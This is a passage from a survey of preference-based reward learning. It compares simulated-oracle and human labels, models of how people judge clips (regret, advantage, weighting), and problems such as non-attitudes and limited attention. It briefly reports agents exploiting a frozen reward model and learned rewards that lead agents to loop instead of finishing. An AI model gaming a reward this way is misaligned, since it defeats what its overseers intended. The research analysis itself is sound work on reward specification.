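Another possibility is that people agreed on a standard that differed from the programmed one. By the eighth batch they agreed strongly on most of the standing pairs, and their agent ended up furthest behind on standing. But their labels for standing also came slightly closer to the oracle's in the later batches, which counts against this explanation.

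It may also have mattered that labelling stopped early, because the agents spent the last 310,000 steps, or 62% of training, maximising a reward model that was no longer being corrected. Ibarz and colleagues had found that agents in some Atari games learn to exploit a frozen reward model. The crowd's reward model may have been easier to exploit, or worse at scoring behaviour absent from its training data. These results aren't enough to distinguish this from the other explanations, but collecting labels until the end of training would have helped.

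Metcalf and colleagues say their results still justify using oracles to develop methods and to test which parts of a method matter. They expect conclusions from such experiments to carry over to people until the final round of feedback. They call the gap at the end "especially concerning" and advise anyone who uses human labels to measure their quality.

The defence is reasonable for judging roughly whether a method works. It is weaker for judging which of two methods is better, because the experiment used only one learning algorithm. If human labels lowered every method's score by the same amount, comparisons using oracle labels would still identify the better method, but human labels could hurt some methods much more than others.

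### When the labeller changes the ranking

*Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) compares three reward models using both kinds of label. The simplest scores each step separately, like the 2017 version. The second has a memory of earlier steps. The third, introduced in the paper, also learns how much weight each step should have in the comparison.

Their agents learned *offline*, meaning from a fixed recording of behaviour instead of by acting and seeing what happened, so people and the oracle could label the same clips throughout. The table gives average scores over several recordings for each kind of task. For the robot arm, the score is the percentage of successful attempts. For the others, a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

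| Task | Labels | Each step separately | With memory | Memory and weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and hopping | Oracle | 79.6 | 85.6 | 80.1 |
| | People | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | Oracle | 77.3 | 73.4 | 77.6 |
| | People | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |
| Maze | Oracle | 26.3 | 39.0 | 50.0 |
| | People | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |

On the walking and hopping tasks, testing only with an oracle would have led someone to choose the second model and conclude that weights were unnecessary. But with human labels, the model with weights was best by almost 13 points. Kim and colleagues warn that tests with an oracle can therefore be misleading.

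They found that people and the oracle often disagreed. In one pair of clips from the maze, for example, the oracle preferred a robot that was closer to the goal but had flipped over. In another pair, it did not account for a walking robot falling down.

This is good evidence that the choice of labeller can change which method looks best, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The simplest model's average fell by 17 points on the walking and hopping tasks, entirely because of the one-legged Hopper. On one Hopper recording its score dropped from 62.8 to 11.6, with large differences between runs, while on the two-legged Walker it did about equally well with either kind of label. The human labellers had also invented the new model, so they knew what it was meant to capture, although nothing suggests that they labelled dishonestly.

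The maze results are even less certain. In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, An, Lee and colleagues (2023) point out a serious bug in the software for this task. The recordings are based on a goal that moves from one attempt to the next, but the test always puts it in the same place. When they corrected this, standard algorithms scored far lower. The score of one algorithm trained on the programmed reward fell from 62.0 to 1.5 on one maze.

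An and colleagues found that the effect of changing the labeller could also depend on the policy-learning algorithm. They combined Kim's reward model with IQL and CQL, two standard algorithms for learning from recordings. Switching from human to oracle labels made little difference with IQL, but performance dropped sharply with CQL. Their own method, which doesn't use a reward model, had the best average performance with both kinds of label. They advise against treating the two kinds as interchangeable.

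These scores can also vary widely for reasons other than the type of label. On one Hopper recording, Kim and colleagues reported 84.5 for their reward model with IQL and 500 human labels. An and colleagues used the original code and the same labels and got 59.7. In Kim's experiments, switching from oracle to human labels lowered this model's score on that recording by about ten points, less than half the difference between the two groups' scores.

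### Ten labels in 2026

*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent comparison. Its method starts with ten labelled pairs. It uses a model trained on videos of human activities to find similar clips in the recording, and copies the labels to thousands of new pairs. The average score was 78.6 with oracle labels and 75.5 with human ones.

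The paper describes this as a test on six datasets but lists seven, and the averages cover all seven. The last column of the table comes from a separate check in the same paper, in which the researchers trained agents with IQL on a reward of zero at every step, so the agents had no information about the goal.

| Recording | Oracle labels | Human labels | Reward always zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, half expert | 105.7 | 109.3 | 53.6 |
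| Walker, partly trained | 66.3 | 59.4 | 19.4 |
| Walker, half expert | 108.1 | 90.8 | 100.7 |
| Opening a door | 84.0 | 85.6 | 59.6 |
| Opening a drawer | 71.2 | 70.4 | 61.0 |
| Sliding a plate | 57.6 | 55.9 | 38.4 |
| Sweeping | 57.6 | 56.8 | 46.6 |
| Average | 78.6 | 75.5 | 54.2 |

The whole gap comes from Walker. On the other five recordings, human labels did very slightly better, with an average of 75.6 against 75.2.

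The last column shows that a high score from training on recordings doesn't necessarily mean the labels helped. On the Walker recording that is half expert behaviour, an agent trained with a reward of zero scored 100.7, more than the agent trained on human labels. IQL keeps the agent's behaviour close to the recording, so a recording full of good walking produces good walking almost whatever the reward is. Door opening is a better test, since human and oracle labels each raised the score about 25 points above the score with a reward of zero.

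Luu and colleagues left one Hopper recording out of the comparison. They had used human labels for it in their main experiments because oracle labels, even in large numbers, were ineffective with every method they tried. But Kim and colleagues had found that oracle labels worked much better than human ones on the same recording with the simplest reward model. Because these results conflict, Hopper alone can't safely support a conclusion about either labeller.

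The test also provides little evidence about long labelling projects. Ten comparisons take a person about a minute, which is hardly enough time for them to get tired or change their mind, and the video model supplies nearly all the labels used in training.

### The same few labels

Several papers that test on human labels reuse the same ones. Luu and colleagues took their human labels for Hopper and Walker from Kim's dataset, which An and colleagues also used. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) uses the labels from both of the 2023 papers, 100 to 500 pairs per recording. Success in all of these papers is therefore weaker evidence than if each had used different labellers.

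These labellers were also following detailed written rules. Kim told the Walker labellers to mark down a robot that was about to fall or was walking abnormally, even if it had travelled further. An told labellers judging a kitchen robot to prefer whichever robot had completed more of the required tasks in the right order, which is close to what the programmed reward counts. A person applying a rule like that is estimating by eye what the oracle calculates. The test can therefore show whether people apply the rule accurately, but not what they would have preferred without it.

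How human labels compare with oracle labels may depend on who the labellers are and how they are prepared. *Uni-RLHF* (2024) collected large sets of labels from crowdworkers, and agents trained on those labels were competitive with agents trained on carefully designed rewards. But its researchers warn that the number of labellers and the details of the set-up can change the final performance considerably. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), training people to judge clips in a particular way sometimes improved the learned reward and sometimes made it worse.

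### Who keeps the score?

Suppose a programmed reward measures only how fast a robot moves, while people also care about whether it stays upright. The agent trained on oracle labels runs fast but bent double, so it scores 10 on the programmed reward, and people would give it 6. The agent trained on human labels is slower but upright, so it scores 8 on the programmed reward, and people would give it 9. If a paper reports only the programmed reward, the agent trained on human labels will appear to do 80% as well as the one trained on oracle labels, even though people would score the oracle-trained agent only two-thirds as high as the human-trained one.

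The bias doesn't always lower the score for human labels. An agent trained on them scores higher if people add a preference that happens to help with the programmed goal, as they did with Ant and Enduro, and lower if the preference competes with that goal. It never gains points just because people wanted something better than what the program rewards.

Kim and colleagues justify using the programmed reward by saying that their labellers were experts who knew the tasks. This would be convincing if the experts had wanted exactly what the program rewards, but the same paper shows that they marked down flips and falls that the programmed reward did not account for.

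The score can also fail to reflect problems that a person would see at once. Metcalf and colleagues show behaviours from their human-trained agents, and the robot that was supposed to walk is running, with both feet off the ground, despite a normalised return of 0.80 for walking. It is hard to tell whether the robot that was supposed to run is running too.

Some low scores, however, reflect real failures. The labels led to a Pong agent that dropped the ball on purpose and a Montezuma's Revenge character that wandered in circles. The labellers would presumably have rejected both behaviours, so the low programmed scores were justified, even if they were low for a different reason.

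The problem should be smallest when the score is success or failure, because people and programs rarely disagree about whether a door is open. Human and oracle labels did give nearly equal results on Luu's four robot-arm tasks. The large gap was on Walker, where the score depends on speed and energy and the instructions told labellers to consider how the robot walked. Luu's agent trained on human labels may have scored 90.8 instead of 108.1 partly because it was doing what the labellers had asked. The score alone isn't enough to tell whether this happened, and the paper doesn't report a comparison of the two robots' gaits.

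A fairer test would be to show people both finished agents, without saying which is which, and ask which does the task better. Kim and colleagues did something similar when they compared pairs of anonymised agents 40 times and preferred the ones trained with their own reward model. But they were comparing two reward models, and the judges were again the researchers. None of these experiments had new judges compare an agent trained on human labels with one trained on an oracle's. A few hundred judgments would have been enough to compare the finished robots, and Metcalf's crowd gave about 280,000 during training.

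## What do people judge by when they compare two clips?

A simulated oracle picks the clip with the larger sum of rewards, and researchers usually fit reward models as if people did roughly the same. But people may also consider what is likely to happen after the clip ends, whether the agent chose well, what happened a moment earlier, or what they think the agent can do. If they do, a reward function learned by treating their answers as comparisons of summed reward will misrepresent what they want.

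### Sums and regret

Suppose an agent is five steps from its goal and each step has a reward of −1. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the sum model gives each an even chance of being preferred. Most people would surely pick the clip that leaves the agent three steps from the goal instead of seven.

The regret model of Knox and colleagues accounts for this. Write V(s) for the largest total reward the agent could still collect from state s. When nothing is random, a clip that starts in state s and ends in state s′ has

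regret = V(s) − (partial return + V(s′)).

In the example, V is −5 at the start, −3 after two steps towards the goal and −7 after two steps away. The regrets are therefore −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 and −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Under the model, the probability that a person prefers the first clip is the logistic function of the second clip's regret minus the first's. The difference here is 4, so the probability is 0.98.

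If chance plays a part, the formula compares each action with the best one available, judging both by their average results:

regret = sum over the steps of V(s) − Q(s, a),

where Q(s, a) is the average total reward if the agent takes action a in state s and acts perfectly afterwards. As in the earlier gambling example, luck then makes no difference.

The two models agree if both clips start in the same state and run to the end of the task, provided nothing is random. They disagree mostly because clips are short. In chess, where the only reward comes at the end, every clip from the middle of a game has a partial return of zero. The sum model therefore treats all such clips as ties, even if one shows a player giving away the queen. Knox and colleagues compare a clip of a car speeding towards a brick wall, which stops before the crash, with a clip of a car escaping a crash with only a scrape.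 The sum model ranks the first clip higher because the scrape is penalised, while the crash into the wall happens after the clip ends.

### The delivery study

Knox and colleagues built a simple driving game on a ten-by-ten grid to find out which model fits people better. A delivery van earns 50 for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ends the game. The van loses 1 for each move on a white road and 2 for each move on brick. A coin adds 1 and a roadblock subtracts 1.

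The labellers were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They learned these rewards as dollar amounts, practised driving the van, and then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers removed anyone who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

On comparisons held back from fitting, the regret model had an average cross-entropy loss of 0.57 and the sum model 0.62, while guessing would give 0.69. This means the regret model typically assigned a probability of 57% to the answer a person gave, compared with 54% for the sum model and 50% for guessing. The regret model was better, but it still predicted individual answers poorly. Ties explain some of the remaining loss, since the loss for a tie is never below 0.69.

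The researchers also grouped pairs that had the same difference in partial return. Within these groups, people tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's prospects more, with a rank correlation of about 0.3. The sum model cannot account for this effect.

To test whether better predictions led to better behaviour, the researchers divided the comparisons into smaller sets, learned a reward function from each set, and computed the best policy for it. With sets of about 180 comparisons or more, both models always produced near-optimal driving, meaning a score above 0.9 on a scale where random driving scores 0 and perfect driving scores 1. With sets of about 18 to 90, the regret model did so more often than the sum model, even though the researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons solely to improve the sum model's results. With the first batch alone, the sum model did worse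 than random driving.

This is good evidence that people look beyond the rewards inside a clip, at least in this game. But the researchers instructed the workers to maximise the van's financial outcome, which may have encouraged them to think about what would happen after the clip ended. The study shows how people apply a goal they were given, and they may judge differently when the goal is their own.

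Regret is also harder to compute than a sum. V depends on the reward function, which the program is still learning, so in principle the program has to solve the whole task again every time it adjusts its estimate. Knox and colleagues avoided this by working out in advance how many coins, sheep and other features each of a set of policies would meet from every square. The program could then estimate V for any candidate reward by weighting each policy's totals and taking the highest result. This is manageable on a grid of 100 squares but much harder in a complex task.

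### Mistaking advantage for reward

Reward models based on sums work better than we would expect if people judge by regret. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, offer an explanation. A program that fits sums to regret-based answers learns the *optimal advantage*, which is minus the regret of a single step, and then uses it as if it were the reward.

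The table applies this to the agent walking to its goal. The last column adds a constant to the advantage, an error that comparisons between clips of equal length can't reveal.

| Move | True reward | Advantage | Advantage plus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the goal | −1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Standing still | −1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Away from the goal | −1 | −2 | −0.5 |

An agent given the exact advantage as its reward still walks to the goal, because every other move gets a negative reward. It also learns faster, because the reward immediately distinguishes good moves from bad ones. The true reward is the same for every move, so an agent trained on it has to reach the goal many times to discover which moves helped. The advantage equals the true reward plus potential shaping, with V as the potential, so the best policy stays the same. The labellers who gave credit for progress towards overtaking in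 Enduro may have been judging roughly by advantage.

Because of the constant in the last column, an agent that steps towards the goal and back again gains 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 on every round trip, so it earns the most by never reaching the goal. More generally, if the learned function gives any loop a positive total, the agent will avoid finishing. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will try to finish even when the task should continue.

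A safer approach is to skip reinforcement learning and take the action with the highest advantage in each state. Adding a constant doesn't change which action that is. Knox and colleagues compared this approach with using the learned function as a reward in 1,080 simulated runs. The results differed in only 75 runs, and in 73 of those the totals around loops correctly predicted which approach would do better. Letting clips continue past the end of an episode reduced the error but did not remove it.

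An advantage function, like regret, can mislead in a new environment even if it is exact. Suppose someone blocks the path to the goal. An agent with the true reward can look for a detour, because every step has the same penalty and the goal is still worth reaching. An agent with the old advantage function loses 2 for its first step backwards and nothing for walking into the obstruction, because the function records how good each move was when the path was open, not the rewards that made it good.

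The 2023 paper also uses the idea to reinterpret how chatbots are trained. Developers usually train a model to maximise a learned score for each answer separately, even though the answer may affect the rest of the conversation. This is hard to justify if the score is a reward, because rewards are supposed to add up over time, but it makes sense if the score is an advantage, which already includes later consequences. The code is the same under either interpretation. But the advantage interpretation requires labellers to consider how an answer will affect later turns, and the paper doesn't test whether they do.

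### What happened earlier in the clip

Both models described so far add up a number for each step and give every step equal weight. Kim and colleagues doubt that people judge this way. A labeller watches a clip as a video, so early events can affect how they judge later ones, and psychologists have found that striking moments disproportionately affect how people remember an experience. Kim and colleagues also cite an eye-tracking study in which video-game players took longer, and moved their eyes more, at moments that could bring a large reward or penalty.

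Their Preference Transformer therefore replaces the plain sum with

w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_H r_H,

where H is the number of steps. Each reward r can depend on everything in the clip up to that step, and each weight w can depend on the whole clip. If a robot walks well for two steps and then stumbles, the rewards might be 1, 1 and −1. The plain sum is 1, which beats a clip of a robot standing still with a total of 0. With weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the stumble dominates, the total becomes −0.6, and the robot that did nothing wins.

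Kim and colleagues also taught the simulated Hopper to do two backflips in one jump, using 300 human comparisons. The same training with a step-by-step reward failed, probably because the robot's position at any moment doesn't show how many times it has already flipped.

In a maze, the learned weights rose sharply when the robot turned towards the goal and when it flipped onto its back. This suggests, but doesn't establish, that people gave those moments extra weight. A labeller who judged by regret would also judge a clip less favourably for the flip, because a robot on its back has poor prospects. The two explanations predict similar answers here, and a flexible network could fit those answers whichever is correct.

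### What the labeller thinks the agent can do

The regret model assumes that people imagine a perfect agent taking over when the clip ends. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) propose that people instead imagine the agent they believe they are training. Their example is a choice between a short road along a cliff and a longer road inland. Suppose arriving by the cliff road is worth 10, arriving by the inland road 8, and going over the edge −100. A perfect driver should take the cliff road, but a driver with a 5% chance of going over would average 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 there and should go inland. Two labellers with the same values could therefore give opposite answers if they disagree about the driver's skill.

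To test whether such beliefs affect people's answers, the researchers showed one group a video of a simulated car driving well and another group one of the car drifting across lanes and crashing. A third group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips in which the car drove legally, but faster in one and more cautiously in the other. People who had seen the crashes favoured the cautious clips more than people who had seen good driving did (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

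The evidence is weaker than it looks from the p-value. Of the 259 people who took part, the researchers analysed 138, or 46 per group, and counted only answers given with extremely high confidence. Besides lowering people's opinion of the car, the crash video may have made them think harder about accidents, which would have the same effect on their answers.

Dandekar and colleagues then used simulated labels to test how much a labeller's mistaken belief about the agent would matter. The agent had to reach a goal on a small grid without stepping off a cliff, and some share of its moves were random. Accurate beliefs usually led to higher returns. When no moves were random, labels from a labeller who knew this led to an average return of 7.92, compared with 3.47 for one who expected half to be random. When half were random, the average was −7.36 with the correct belief and −8.45 when the labeller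 expected no random moves. But when 10% were random, the labeller who expected none did better (3.11) than the one who knew the true share (1.47).

Labellers also have difficulty knowing what to believe about the agent's ability, because what matters is how capable it will be after training on their answers. Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling labellers about known limitations and showing them the agent's latest behaviour as training proceeds. An oracle doesn't need this information, because its answer about the cliff road doesn't depend on how capable the agent is.

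### Training the labeller

Researchers can also try to change how people answer, instead of changing the model to fit people. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tests three ways of doing this in much the same delivery game: displaying each clip's partial return or regret on the screen, teaching people to calculate it, and changing the wording of the question. In the wording experiment, some people answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", some answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?", and the rest answered "Which path do you prefer?"

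One version added tunnels that send the van to a random place. In that version, the researchers tried to steer people towards judging clips by regret or by the *change in expected return*, which counts both luck and where the clip ends. The table compares each group with people who received no such guidance.

| Intervention | Intended rule | Did answers move towards the rule? | Did the learned reward improve? |
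|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the number | Sum | Yes | Yes |
| | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching the rule | Sum | Yes | No, it got worse |
| | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching the rule, then changing the game | Sum | Yes | Yes |
| | Regret | No | Yes |
| Changing the question | Sum | Slightly | Yes |
| | Regret | Not significantly | Yes |
| Changing the question, with random tunnels | Change in expected return | Not significantly | Yes |
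| | Regret | Not significantly | Mixed |

Apart from the experiment that displayed the numbers, each group had only nine or ten people, and the last column relies on the researchers' reading of graphs. Displaying the numbers is impossible in practice, because it requires already knowing the reward function.

People who learned to add up the rewards in each clip followed that rule more closely, but the program learned a worse reward function from their answers. The researchers attribute this to the identifiability problems of partial return, which is the sum of a clip's rewards. Getting people to follow a rule helps only if their answers then contain enough information about the goal.

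Teaching people to judge by regret did not carry over to a new game where a spaceship had to reach Earth. The researchers suspect that the calculation tired people out. But untrained people's choices already fitted the regret model better than trained people's choices fitted the sum model, so there was less room for improvement. This supports the original delivery study's finding that regret is closer to how people naturally judge.

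Small changes in wording can have unintended effects. In the game with tunnels, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people consider the change in expected return, but the only significant shift it produced was towards regret.

The researchers say that their methods change how a person expresses their reward function, not the function itself. They compare labelling to answering a survey, where the result depends partly on how the question is worded. On this view, better instructions improve the measurement. The question "Which path do you prefer?" is ambiguous, and if half the labellers judge outcomes while the other half judge decisions, a program that interprets all their answers the same way will get some of them wrong. Asking about both outcomes and decisions could reveal more than asking about either one, since people can say that winning a lottery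 is better than losing it and also that buying the ticket was a bad decision.

But the experiments can't show that people's values stay the same, because the researchers supplied those values by teaching everyone the same scoring rules before they compared any clips. Outside such a game, a labeller may care about something the taught rule leaves out. Someone who learns to judge a walking robot by adding up its speed at each step may stop marking it down for moving in a way that would frighten a child. The labeller's answers would become more consistent and fit the model better, but the data would no longer reflect that concern.

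Researchers could check this by building one agent from answers given with the training and another from answers given without it, then asking the same people which agent they would rather have. None of the experiments did this.

### Values and choice rules together

All these models are meant to infer people's values from their choices, and each needs a rule that connects the two. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer can't learn this rule from the same choices without further assumptions, even if the observer knows exactly what a person would do in every situation.

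We can model a person as a reward function R and a *planner*, which turns R into behaviour. If a planner that maximises R fits the behaviour, so does a planner that minimises −R. A labeller who always picks the upright robot over the fallen one may like upright robots and pick what they like, or like fallen robots and pick what they dislike. More choices can't distinguish these explanations, because both predict the same answer every time.

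Any reward function can fit a person's behaviour if the planner is strange enough. The person might want nothing and act out of habit, or want only to perform the exact actions they perform. An agent trying to serve such a person has no safe option, because whatever it does, its loss under at least one of the possible reward functions is at least half the worst possible loss.

When several explanations fit, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing both adds little more than two minus signs to the program, so the reversed explanation is about as simple as the original. The explanations based on habit or on wanting the actions themselves are among the simplest, because they need only a description of the behaviour and a few extra instructions.

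The sensible explanation is probably longer because it has to specify people's biases in detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but do not prove it. Their results also assume a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any explanation short.

People nevertheless work out each other's wishes every day, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. Asking labellers for the better clip relies on one such assumption, that most of them try to pick it. This assumption is reasonable, and for practical purposes it rules out the reversed explanation.

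It does not settle less extreme cases. A labeller who prefers the inland road may be unusually afraid of accidents, or may have ordinary fears and a low opinion of the driver. Either way, the labeller is honestly trying to pick the better clip. A program that assumes the wrong explanation will learn the wrong values, and collecting more of the same comparisons may not correct it.

### How far do modest assumptions go?

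Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner from data with as few assumptions as possible. They used demonstrations, not comparisons, from simulated people finding their way around thousands of small grids. Some of these people were short-sighted, some misjudged risks, and some gave in to nearby temptations. The researchers assumed that a person plans in the same way on every grid, and either that the person is close to rational or that the observer already knows what the person wants on some of the grids.

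These assumptions made a large difference. When the program started from a model of a perfect planner and adjusted it to fit the behaviour, the rewards it inferred led to about 86% of the best possible score, compared with below 3% without that starting point. Giving the program the rewards on some grids worked about as well, at just under 90%. Both approaches beat treating everyone as perfectly rational (67%) or as rational with random errors (80%).

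This flexibility made the program perform worse when the simulated person planned perfectly, because it represented the planner as a neural network, which could only approximate good planning. The network reached about 87% in that case, compared with 98% for an exact model of a perfect planner. But the same exact model reached only 9% when the person made random errors. Shah and colleagues recommend combining learning from data with what is already known about human biases. They tested no real people, and most of their simulated people were close to rational, as the program assumed.

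*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can learn from someone who is still finding out what they like, such as a film viewer trying different genres. It first makes the weak assumption that the viewer's average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero over time. The observer can then do well by predicting that the viewer's latest choice is the best one. But the observer can't work out how much the viewer likes the other options, because someone who settles on thrillers may never reveal whether they find comedies nearly as good or unbearable.

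The observer can learn more under a stronger assumption. Suppose the viewer gradually learns their own tastes and picks better films more often, according to a known formula much like Bradley-Terry. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer can then estimate how much the viewer likes every option, apart from a constant. This extra knowledge comes from the formula, so if the viewer's mistakes follow a different one, the estimates will be wrong even after many choices.

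A simulated oracle avoids this difficulty because the programmer decides both what it values and how it chooses. The learner is usually given the same choice rule, so the experiment can't show what happens when the rule is wrong. Researchers can create a mismatch on purpose, as in the 2023 study of advantage, which generated preferences from regret and then fitted a model that assumed they came from summed reward. Such experiments can measure the damage from a particular mistake, but only studies of people can show which mistake the usual reward model makes.

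## What if people have no settled preference, disagree or are misled?

Any rule labellers use to compare clips assumes that they want something definite. A programmed reward meets this assumption because it gives the same clip the same score every time, is the only reward in use, and is computed from the true state of the simulation. People, however, may have no view about a pair of clips until someone asks. They may also want different things from each other, and they can judge only what they see.

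### Answers made up on the spot

People often answer survey questions about which they have no opinion. Philip Converse found in 1964 that when the same people answered the same political questions months apart, many gave essentially random answers. Such an answer is called a *non-attitude*. In other cases people form a *constructed preference* on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. This helps explain why people choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% mortality rate.

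*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many of the labels used to train language models are of these two kinds. It places labels on a spectrum according to how much they reveal about a person's values. Non-attitudes reveal nothing, and constructed preferences reveal something about what the person was considering at the time. Genuine preferences reveal the most and tend to stay the same over time and when the question is reworded. The paper also allows for *measurement artifacts*, which come from a fault in the task or from a labeller who didn't read the answer.

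They looked for all four in PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. In 44 cases, the same person rated the same answer to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. They sorted these cases by hand.

| Kind of label | Cases | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A chatbot's reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | Leave out or give less weight |
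| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | An answer that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen labellers |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | Train on it |

The researchers sorted the cases by whether they could imagine anyone having a stable preference about the content. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar pleasantries as non-attitudes because they couldn't think of a good reason for the scores to differ. But the labeller may have had a reason, such as finding a stock greeting pleasant the first time and tiresome the third time. The researchers also looked only at contradictory ratings, so the table doesn't show how common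 non-attitudes are among labels in general.

It is also unclear how far these results apply to comparisons. Someone who scores a greeting 50 one day and 100 the next may still prefer it to a rude reply on both days. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing between two concrete answers can be easier than answering an abstract question, and that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They worry more about judgments of harm, political neutrality and other contested matters.

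Their second dataset, PluriHarms, contains judgments of this kind, with 100 people rating how harmful various prompts were. The researchers found three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent apart from the wording. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's ratings of the two prompts differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 and a reworded version 0.

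In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher, on average, than the less consistent half. When the researchers removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. The inconsistency was therefore not random in the way a simulated oracle's flips are. If labellers with no view chose at random, their answers would cancel out over enough labels, as those flips do.

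This shows that the verdict can depend heavily on whose ratings count, but not that the consistent raters were right. Part of the link between consistency and strictness may also be arithmetic. If someone scores nearly every prompt between 90 and 100, their repeat scores for a prompt will rarely be 15 points apart, so they will look consistent even if they aren't thinking carefully. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters produces a better reward model.

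One suggestion is to repeat some questions, reword others and swap the order of the options, then give less weight to people whose answers change. Developers could do this for a small share of the data to limit the cost. They probably can't screen out inconsistent people in advance, because demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency in PluriHarms.

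Repeating a question also can't reveal that a labeller consistently interprets it differently than intended. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and each will repeat their own answers next week. To find this problem, developers have to interview labellers or check whether the same item works differently in different groups.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a better noise model, such as one that estimates each labeller's reliability, can handle some constructed preferences. If a person picks answer A in 75% of contexts, it can be reasonable to treat this as a weak preference for A. But a labeller with a non-attitude has no preference to estimate, and if a labeller's choices follow the wording, a reward model may learn to reward the wording.

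Ambiguous labels may also be one reason why reward models fail to reproduce their training data. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) studied a reward model trained on a public Anthropic dataset of about 160,000 comparisons. In 26% of pairs, the trained model gave the higher score to the answer people had rejected. A separate language model agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs where the reward model matched that label both before and after this training, but on only 34% of the pairs where it failed to match both times. Many of the disputed labels may therefore be unclear or careless, although the two models could also be wrong in the same way about what people wanted.

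### Close or hidden?

People may have a settled preference but fail to notice the difference that matters. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models this by adding attention to the Bradley-Terry formula:

log(p / (1 − p)) = η + β(R(A) − R(B)).

Here p is the probability that the labeller picks A, and R is the value the labeller would give each answer after considering everything relevant. β measures how strongly the difference in R between the two answers affects the labeller's choice, and it can vary from pair to pair. η represents a habit, such as picking the more confident answer.

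Suppose η is zero and people pick A 60% of the time, so the left-hand side is about 0.4. The two answers may differ in value by only 0.4 and be easy to judge (β = 1), or differ by 4 and be hard to judge (β = 0.1). Xing calls the first comparison "hard because close" and the second "hard because hidden". The usual reward model treats both as a small difference in value, but in the second case the preferred answer may be much better, for instance because the other contains a subtle error.

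More labels can't separate the two explanations, because any values could fit the choices if combined with the right habits, much as with Armstrong and Mindermann's planners. Even when β, which measures labellers' attention, is known, the number of labels needed to tell which answer is better grows with 1/β² when attention is low, so reducing β to a tenth means the learner needs about 100 times as many labels.

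Uneven attention can also make the reward model rank answers in the wrong order. Suppose A is better than B, and B is better than C. People pick A 60% of the time against either B or C, but pick B over C 88% of the time, perhaps because C's mistake stands out next to B. The majority is right about every pair. But if the learner sees each pair equally often, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks the answers by their average win rate. A wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 64%, so the reward model puts B first.

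No set of scores can reproduce all three percentages. If each answer had a single score, the log-odds around the loop from A to B to C and back to A would add to zero. Here they add to 0.4 + 2 − 0.4 = 2. Xing looked for loops like this in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. Excluding ties and rarely compared pairs of models left 15,001 votes on 32 models. Loops accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where every model had a single score, so only chance could produce loops.

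This is good evidence that no single set of scores fits the votes exactly, but the misfit is small. It is only weak evidence about attention, as Xing acknowledges, because the votes are pooled across many people and prompts, which can produce loops even if everyone pays full attention.

The remedy is to give labellers more time, information or help, so that the important differences are easier to see. Choosing more informative pairs is no substitute, because a learner that looks for pairs on which people are evenly split may find the ones they can't judge. If attention is zero and there is no habit, the labels are as unpredictable as a coin toss and contain no information about which answer is better.

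### One score for many people

An even split can also mean that people want different things. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. The developers ask users whether they want information about the Pell Grant, an American grant for students from low-income families. Most users come from richer families and would rather see something else.

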